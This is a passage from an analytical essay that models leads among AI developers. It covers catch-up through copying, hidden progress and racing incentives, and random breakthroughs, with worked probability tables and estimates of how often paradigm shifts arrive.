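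Gan's model also implies that the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability, which looks too low. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so 13% of the pace corresponds to 1.7% of the compute. The companies considered in Epoch AI's essay on compute-poor developers had about a tenth of the leaders' compute, which would give them 32% of the pace under Gan's assumption.

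He kept the six-month lag and tried followers whose own research ran at 27% and 42% of the leader's pace. They caught up in 9.1 and 7.6 months. If a tenth of the compute is a better guess, a follower would catch up with a halted leader in eight or nine months, not twelve. Epoch AI was comparing companies, though, and the gap between two countries could be larger or smaller.

### Progress that rivals can't see

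A follower can copy or respond to only what it knows about. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each go as slowly as they like but have the same top speed, so the follower can gain ground only if the leader slows down. If the better system gets too far ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The leader may therefore pause until the follower catches up, so that both can continue at a safe pace.

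In one version, each firm's new capability stays hidden until it releases the system, after a delay of L. Suppose that both have been advancing at the safe pace, which is a fraction g of top speed, and one secretly speeds up. Its rival notices nothing until L has passed, and by then the hidden lead is

L(1 − g)

If the safe pace is half the top speed and a rival can't respond for six months, a firm that cheats by going at top speed gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. The rival can then speed up too, but it can't go faster than the leader, so the lead lasts. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive. When the risk of disaster is moderate, the firms can keep to the safe pace only if the delay is short enough. When the risk is very high, they can do so with any delay, and when it is very low, they can't do so at all.

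In this model, a delay like the three and a half months for Anthropic's Mythos Preview would allow a hidden lead of just under two months at the same safe pace, but only if the rival is holding back. When both firms are already working at top speed, the delay hides each firm's progress without widening the gap between them.

Drew Fudenberg also co-wrote the 1983 paper on patent races, in which a delay helps the follower. The leader is tempted to go slowly to save money, and the follower can catch up before the leader notices. In both models, secrecy helps whichever firm speeds up while the other is going slowly.

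### Why copying alone never takes the lead

In Gan's equation, diffusion falls to zero as the follower catches up. Copying can bring the follower very close to the leader, but to pass, the follower must progress faster through its own research than the leader is progressing. In the constant-speed example, a leader that slowed from 1 point a month to 0.3 would stay ahead, and the gap would settle at 0.75 points. In Gan's full calibration, the leader can cut research from 50% of its compute to about 0.9% and never lose the lead.

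This fits Chinese developers, which have stayed within months of the frontier without topping the Epoch index, but not OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have repeatedly overtaken one another. The equation could reproduce those changes only if the ranking of the three companies' research speeds kept changing, and nothing in the model explains why it would.

The equation also assumes that each developer progresses smoothly over time. OpenAI's lead grew suddenly when it released o1-preview, which used a method no rival had yet shown. A model of paradigm shifts needs to include jumps like this, which come at unpredictable times and sometimes from a developer that was behind.

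## How to put chance breakthroughs into a model of leads

A simple model in which the lead can jump at random needs five numbers. Nobody knows any of them precisely, but the model shows which ones matter most.

### Five numbers and a rule

Suppose two developers make ordinary progress at the same pace, so the lead changes only when one of them makes or copies a breakthrough. L is the lead in months. "The leader" always means the developer that started ahead, so L is negative if the follower passes it.

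The arrival rate, λ, is the expected number of breakthroughs per year. Each breakthrough has a chance q of coming from the follower and 1 − q of coming from the leader. The jump size, J, is the number of months of ordinary progress that a breakthrough equals. The copying lag, τ, is the time between a breakthrough and the other developer having the method too. The share of the old lead that carries over to the new method is c, which is between 0 and 1.

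| Event | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| The leader makes a breakthrough | cL + J |
| The follower makes a breakthrough | cL − J |
| The follower copies the leader, τ months later | L − J |
| The leader copies the follower, τ months later | L + J |

In each row, L is the lead just before the event.

When c is 1, a breakthrough adds to what each developer already has, as reasoning training added to existing base models. When c is 0, the reset is complete, so the old lead no longer matters and the two developers are level once both have the method. *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (2025) has a growth model close to this case, in which every innovator builds on the best existing technology, so a laggard can leapfrog the firms at the frontier.

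The rule assumes that a method is worth as much to the copier as to the finder, which may be wrong if the gain depends on compute. Suppose a leader is 4 months ahead, its follower finds a method worth 9 months, and c is 1. If the leader's larger cluster makes the method worth 11 months to it, its lead grows to 6 months after copying. If the method is worth only 3 months to the leader, it is still 2 months behind after copying.

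### A leader four months ahead

In the main example, the leader is 4 months ahead and one breakthrough arrives every three years on average, so λ is 1/3 per year. The follower makes 40% of the breakthroughs. Every breakthrough is worth 9 months to either developer, and the old lead carries over in full. A breakthrough by the follower changes the lead to 4 − 9 = −5, which puts the leader 5 months behind. When the leader copies the breakthrough, the lead returns to 4.

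Over three years the follower makes 3 × 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.4 breakthroughs on average. Its chance of a breakthrough in any one of the 36 months is 0.4/36, or about 1.1%, so the chance that it makes none in three years is (1 − 0.4/36)^36, or 66.9%. As the intervals get shorter, this chance approaches e^(−0.4), or 67.0%. The follower therefore has about a one-in-three chance of taking the lead at some point in those three years.

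That chance is not 40%, the follower's share of breakthroughs, because the number of breakthroughs is also random. There is a 37% chance (e^(−1)) that neither developer makes one in three years.

If the leader takes 5 months to copy a breakthrough, it can expect to be behind for about 0.4 × 5 = 2 months of the three years. The exact figure is 1.8 months, because some breakthroughs come less than 5 months before the three years end and a few overlap.

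If the leader never copies, it stays behind from the follower's first breakthrough onwards. A rate of 0.4 in 36 months is one every 90 months, so the chance that the first has arrived by month t is 1 − e^(−t/90). Adding up this chance over the whole period gives the expected time behind:

36 − 90 × (1 − e^(−0.4)) = 6.3 months

This assumes nothing else happens. If the leader's own breakthroughs count too, and neither side copies the other, the figure falls to about 4.5 months, because one such breakthrough puts the leader back in front.

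Changing the follower's share of breakthroughs changes all of these results.

| Follower's share | Chance it makes none in three years | Leader's time behind, copying in 5 months | Leader's time behind, never copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 1 month | 3.4 months |
| 40% | 67% | 2 months | 6.3 months |
| 60% | 55% | 3 months | 8.9 months |

*Analysis: calculated from the rule, without breakthroughs by the leader.*

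Jump size, by contrast, matters mainly because it determines whether the follower passes the leader. A jump of 3 months would never put this follower ahead, since the leader would still be a month in front, but any jump of more than 4 months would. A jump of 24 months would put the leader 20 months behind, but the leader would still spend only about 2 months of the three years behind if it could copy the method in 5 months. A method that much better might take longer to copy, and the copying lag would then matter more than the size of the jump.

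Real breakthroughs also vary in size. Suppose small ones are common and large ones rare, so that the chance of a jump larger than x months is e^(−x/a), where a is the average jump.

| Average jump | Chance of overtaking within three years, all jumps equal | Chance of overtaking, jumps vary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 10% |
| 9 months | 33% | 23% |
| 24 months | 33% | 29% |

*Analysis: counts only single breakthroughs large enough to overturn a 4-month lead.*

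A model that uses only the average jump of 3 months gives the leader no chance of losing its position, when the true chance is one in ten.

### Why the spread matters more than the average

Suppose both developers in the main example make breakthroughs and neither copies. On average, the leader makes 0.6 in three years and the follower 0.4, so the average lead grows by 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 months, to 5.8. A smooth model with the same average would predict a lead of 5.8 months and no change of leader. In the jump model, the lead can't be 5.8 months, because each breakthrough shifts it by 9 months.

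| Position after three years | Chance |
|---|---|
| Leader at least 13 months ahead | 34% |
| Leader still 4 months ahead | 46% |
| Leader at least 5 months behind | 20% |

The standard deviation, a measure of the spread, is 9 months, which is larger than the average lead. An investor or government that wants to know whether the leader might be overtaken needs the 20% figure, which can't be worked out from the average alone. If both sides copy within 5 months, the chance that the leader is behind at any given moment falls to about 5%.

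Sports statisticians have tested a related idea on far more data. Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015), in *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, treated the score difference as a random walk, a series of steps that are equally likely to go either way. The chance that a lead of L points survives the remaining time t is then

erf(L / √(4Dt))

where D measures how fast the difference spreads out and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. The formula fits professional basketball well, and it makes an 18-point lead at half-time 90% safe.

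But a basketball game has about 94 baskets, while the AI example has one expected breakthrough. If each developer made half the breakthroughs and neither copied the other, the formula would give the leader a 34% chance of never falling behind in three years. The exact chance is about twice that, largely because there may be no breakthrough. The formula can also overestimate how safe a lead is. In American football, where the most common scores are worth 3 or 7 points, Clauset and colleagues point out that averaging these values underestimates the chance that a few big scores erase a lead that looks safe.

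### When the size of the jump depends on the gap

The jumps so far have not depended on the gaps between developers. *A Toy Model of the Rat Race* (Ben-Avraham, Majumdar and Redner, 2007) ties the size of each jump to those gaps. Competitors move one at a time, in random order. The leader advances by a random distance of up to its lead over the nearest rival. Everyone else advances by a random distance of up to m times their own gap to the leader, so a larger m allows followers to make larger jumps.

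With two competitors, the typical outcome depends on m as follows.

| Value of m | What typically happens |
|---|---|
| Below 0.597 | The leader keeps its place and the gap grows |
| 0.597 to 3.388 | The gap shrinks to almost nothing and progress stops |
| Above 3.388 | The gap grows and the lead changes many times |

The follower can never pass the leader when m is below 1. In simulations with six competitors, the two thresholds fell to about 0.4 and 1.6. Just above the upper threshold, long quiet periods alternated with bursts of rapid advance, while the lead changed hands at a roughly steady rate. In this model, small jumps by followers therefore keep the leader in place, while large ones make progress uneven.

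The average gap in this model can also be misleading, because it can grow while the typical gap shrinks. Suppose each move multiplies the gap by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average gap grows by 5% a move, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a typical history has equal numbers of both moves, and each pair multiplies the gap by 0.9. After 100 moves, the average gap is about 130 times its original size, while the typical gap is less than a hundredth of its original size. The average is so much higher because a few histories end with enormous gaps.

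The thresholds shouldn't be applied to AI. Progress stops in the middle range only because level competitors have no gap to jump from, whereas the value of the transformer didn't depend on how far OpenAI was behind Google. The pattern above the upper threshold is most likely to carry over, because the jump model also produces long quiet periods and sudden changes of leader when breakthroughs are rare and large.

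### How often paradigm shifts arrive

The transformer, scaling and reasoning models are three shifts in the nine years since 2017, or one every three years, the rate in the example. The family tree of landmarks by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives the same rate over this period, with chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) in place of scaling. But it also includes deep learning in 2010 and an early kind of layered neural network in 1967. The rate is one shift every four years counting from 2010, or one every twelve counting from 1967.

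Even if everyone agreed on the list, three events would be too few to estimate the rate precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval for three random events in nine years runs from one every 14 or 15 years to about one a year. At those rates, the chance of at least one more in the next three years is anywhere from 19% to 95%. Starting the count in the year of a breakthrough also makes the rate look higher than it is.

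Alexander uses Lindy's law to avoid estimating a rate. This rule of thumb says that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally revolutionary successor is nine more years. The chance of still having no successor after x more years is 9/(9 + x). For three years this is 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of a new paradigm within that time.

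| Chance of a breakthrough within | Lindy's law, from 2017 | One every 9 years | One every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 28% | 63% |
| 9 years | 50% | 63% | 95% |
| 27 years | 75% | 95% | Over 99% |

The first two methods give nearly the same chance of a breakthrough over three years, but their estimates differ after a long wait. If nine more years passed without a breakthrough, the chance of one in the following three would still be 28% with a known constant rate, but would fall to 14% under Lindy's law.

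This doesn't mean that breakthroughs become harder to find. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the same pattern can arise when the rate is constant but unknown. If the rate is k, the chance of no breakthrough by time t is e^(−kt). If k could equally well be anything from 0 to K, the average of these chances is

(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

which soon becomes almost exactly 1/(Kt), the curve that Lindy's law requires. Each year without a breakthrough is evidence that the rate was low all along.

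The answer depends heavily on which event you count from. If the first reasoning model in September 2024 was a large enough shift to count, only two and a quarter years have passed, and the same formula gives a 57% chance of another within three years. Alexander was asking about a change as big as the transformer, so 25% is a fair application of his rule, but it doesn't cover smaller shifts, which might still change who leads. Ord also warns that the estimate works best for someone who knows only how long the thing has lasted, and people know much more than that about AI.

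### How large the jumps have been

The evidence on the size of breakthroughs is better, because researchers have measured the gains from many individual improvements. If each developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier example about distillation, a compute-equivalent gain of f equals 12 × log₁₀(f) months of that growth.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Months of progress |
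|---|---|---|
| Most improvements that don't depend on scale | Under 1.5 | Under 2 |
| Correction to the scaling laws, 2023 budgets | 3.7 | 7 |
| Reasoning models | About 10 | 12 |
| LSTM to transformer, 2017 budgets | About 77 | 23 |

*Analysis: a conversion at an assumed growth rate, using gains reported in earlier sections.*

The first row comes from Gundlach and colleagues, whose highly skewed results support using jumps of varying size. The months are rough estimates because effective compute may have grown at a different pace in 2017.

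Benchmark scores give a second estimate for reasoning. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, OpenAI's best model before the breakthrough, GPT-4o, scored 128.9, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, which scored 136.4. At the earlier pace of about 8.3 points a year, OpenAI gained about 11 months of progress, going from 5 months behind Google to 6 months ahead. Google needed a little over six months to retake the lead. These figures are close to those in the worked example, but the uncertainty ranges of o1-mini and Gemini overlap, so OpenAI's lead after the breakthrough is uncertain.

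### Growing effort and shared discoveries

The arrival rate probably changes as research effort grows. With a changing rate, the expected number of breakthroughs is the integral of the rate over time, and the chance of none is still e to the power of minus that number. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which in his model doubles research capacity every year. If the breakthrough rate started at one every three years and also doubled every year, about 3.4 breakthroughs would be expected in the next three years. The chance that the follower made none of them would be 26%, compared with 67% at a constant rate.

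New ideas may also become harder to find. Alexander thinks that in most fields growth in the number of researchers roughly offsets this, so the time between advances stays about the same. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems may soon add to their number, so he expects the next paradigm sooner than Lindy's law suggests. A constant rate suits anyone who accepts that the two effects cancel out in most fields but doubts that AI is an exception.

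A change in one developer's research effort can also change both λ and q. Suppose the leader doubles its research and its breakthroughs double, while the follower's effort stays the same. The total rate, λ, rises by 60% and the follower's share, q, falls from 40% to 25%, but the follower still makes an average of 0.4 breakthroughs in three years. The leader's extra spending gives it more chances to extend its lead, but doesn't make a breakthrough by the follower less likely unless the two are searching for the same ideas.

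Developers will often make the same breakthrough at about the same time. DeepSeek was working on reasoning through reinforcement learning before OpenAI showed o1, and other developers may have been too. If the leader would have found a quarter of the follower's breakthroughs at about the same time, the expected number that put it behind in three years is only 0.3. Its chance of avoiding any such breakthrough rises to 74%, and its expected time behind falls from 2 months to 1.5. Release dates are poor evidence of simultaneous discovery, though. DeepSeek and Moonshot released reasoning models on the same day in January 2025, but both had seen o1 four months earlier.

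Secrecy of the kind that Fudenberg and Koh model has the opposite effect, because it delays the start of copying. If the follower used its breakthrough privately for 3 months, and the leader still needed 5 months to copy it, the leader would be behind for 8 months each time, or an average of about 3.2 months over three years. For the first 3 months each time, the leader wouldn't know it was behind.

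### Whether breakthroughs are really sudden

A critic could reject the whole approach by arguing that apparent breakthroughs are sums of small steps. The transformer used attention, which already existed, and years of minor improvements followed. If progress is gradual, λ should be high and J small.

If nine steps worth 1 month each replace the single 9-month breakthrough, and the follower makes 40% of them, the average lead after three years with no copying is still 5.8 months. But the standard deviation falls from 9 months to 3, and the chance that the leader is behind at the end falls from 20% to about 1.6%. Many small steps would make a 4-month lead quite safe, because the follower is unlikely to make nearly all of them.

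That argument requires the steps to be independent and both developers to take part. If one developer makes nine connected improvements in private and then releases a model with all of them, its rivals see a single jump. Predicting leads depends more on how much progress the inventor made before anyone else joined in than on whether that progress was gradual.

The historical record supports both sides to some extent. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. A 2007 jump in computer chess, for example, equaled a little over five years. Jumps of more than about ten years seem rare across technologies. The page considers several reasons why AI might be an exception, including the possibility that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm that somebody will find in a single step. It argues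 that many simple inventions have not caused such jumps, and it describes the other arguments as unconvincing too, but it leaves the question open.

This is good evidence against expecting one discovery to transform AI overnight, but weak evidence about leads. AI Impacts is asking about jumps of ten years, while a breakthrough worth five months is enough to overturn a four-month lead.

Overall trends can also hide such jumps. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend in frontier capability from September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year, even though reasoning models arrived that month. But the frontier is the best score by any developer, and OpenAI was slightly behind it before o1-mini. On Epoch AI's figures, o1-mini raised OpenAI's own best score by 7.5 points and the frontier by only 4.1.

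Individual skills can also jump while overall performance rises steadily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, which models suddenly did much better once users asked them to work step by step. It adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

At the other extreme, a forecast can assume that progress will stop without another breakthrough. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models capability as the sum of one curve for base models and another for reasoning. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential trend until early July 2026, then levels off unless there is another advance as large as reasoning. Capability hasn't levelled off on the Epoch index, where GPT-6 Astra scored 166, 12 points more than Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Either another breakthrough has happened without being widely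 recognized, or ordinary improvements were enough. Anyone can defend a breakthrough model by assuming a hidden breakthrough after the fact, so a fair test has to define in advance what would count as one.

### Data that could test the model

Dated scores for each developer are the best starting point. The jump model predicts that a developer's best score will rise in occasional large steps, each opening a gap over its rivals that closes after a copying lag. A gradual model predicts many small steps and slow changes in the gap. Researchers could fit both models to scores from before 2024 and see which better predicts later changes of leader.

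The tests so far don't settle this. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to 17 frontier models and put the change of pace in April 2024, but its 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. It compared this fit only with a single straight line, not with smooth exponential growth or a sudden step, either of which might fit just as well. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but false alarms were common, so new scores alone can't yet reliably identify a breakthrough.

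Dates from inside the companies would help more. A developer could record when it first made a method work, when it showed the result to outsiders and when it first matched a rival's method. Those three dates would help distinguish secret use from copying and show how often two developers had found the same thing independently. Companies might release these records after a year or two, once the records had little commercial value.

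To measure jump sizes, researchers could repeat the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues with larger models and the methods introduced since 2023. The arrival rate will remain the hardest input to estimate. Its relative error falls with the square root of the number of events, so it is about 58% with three breakthroughs and would still be 10% with a hundred. Researchers could use smaller improvements, which are far more common, to test whether arrivals are random and whether they speed up as research grows, but small improvements may not follow the same pattern as large ones.
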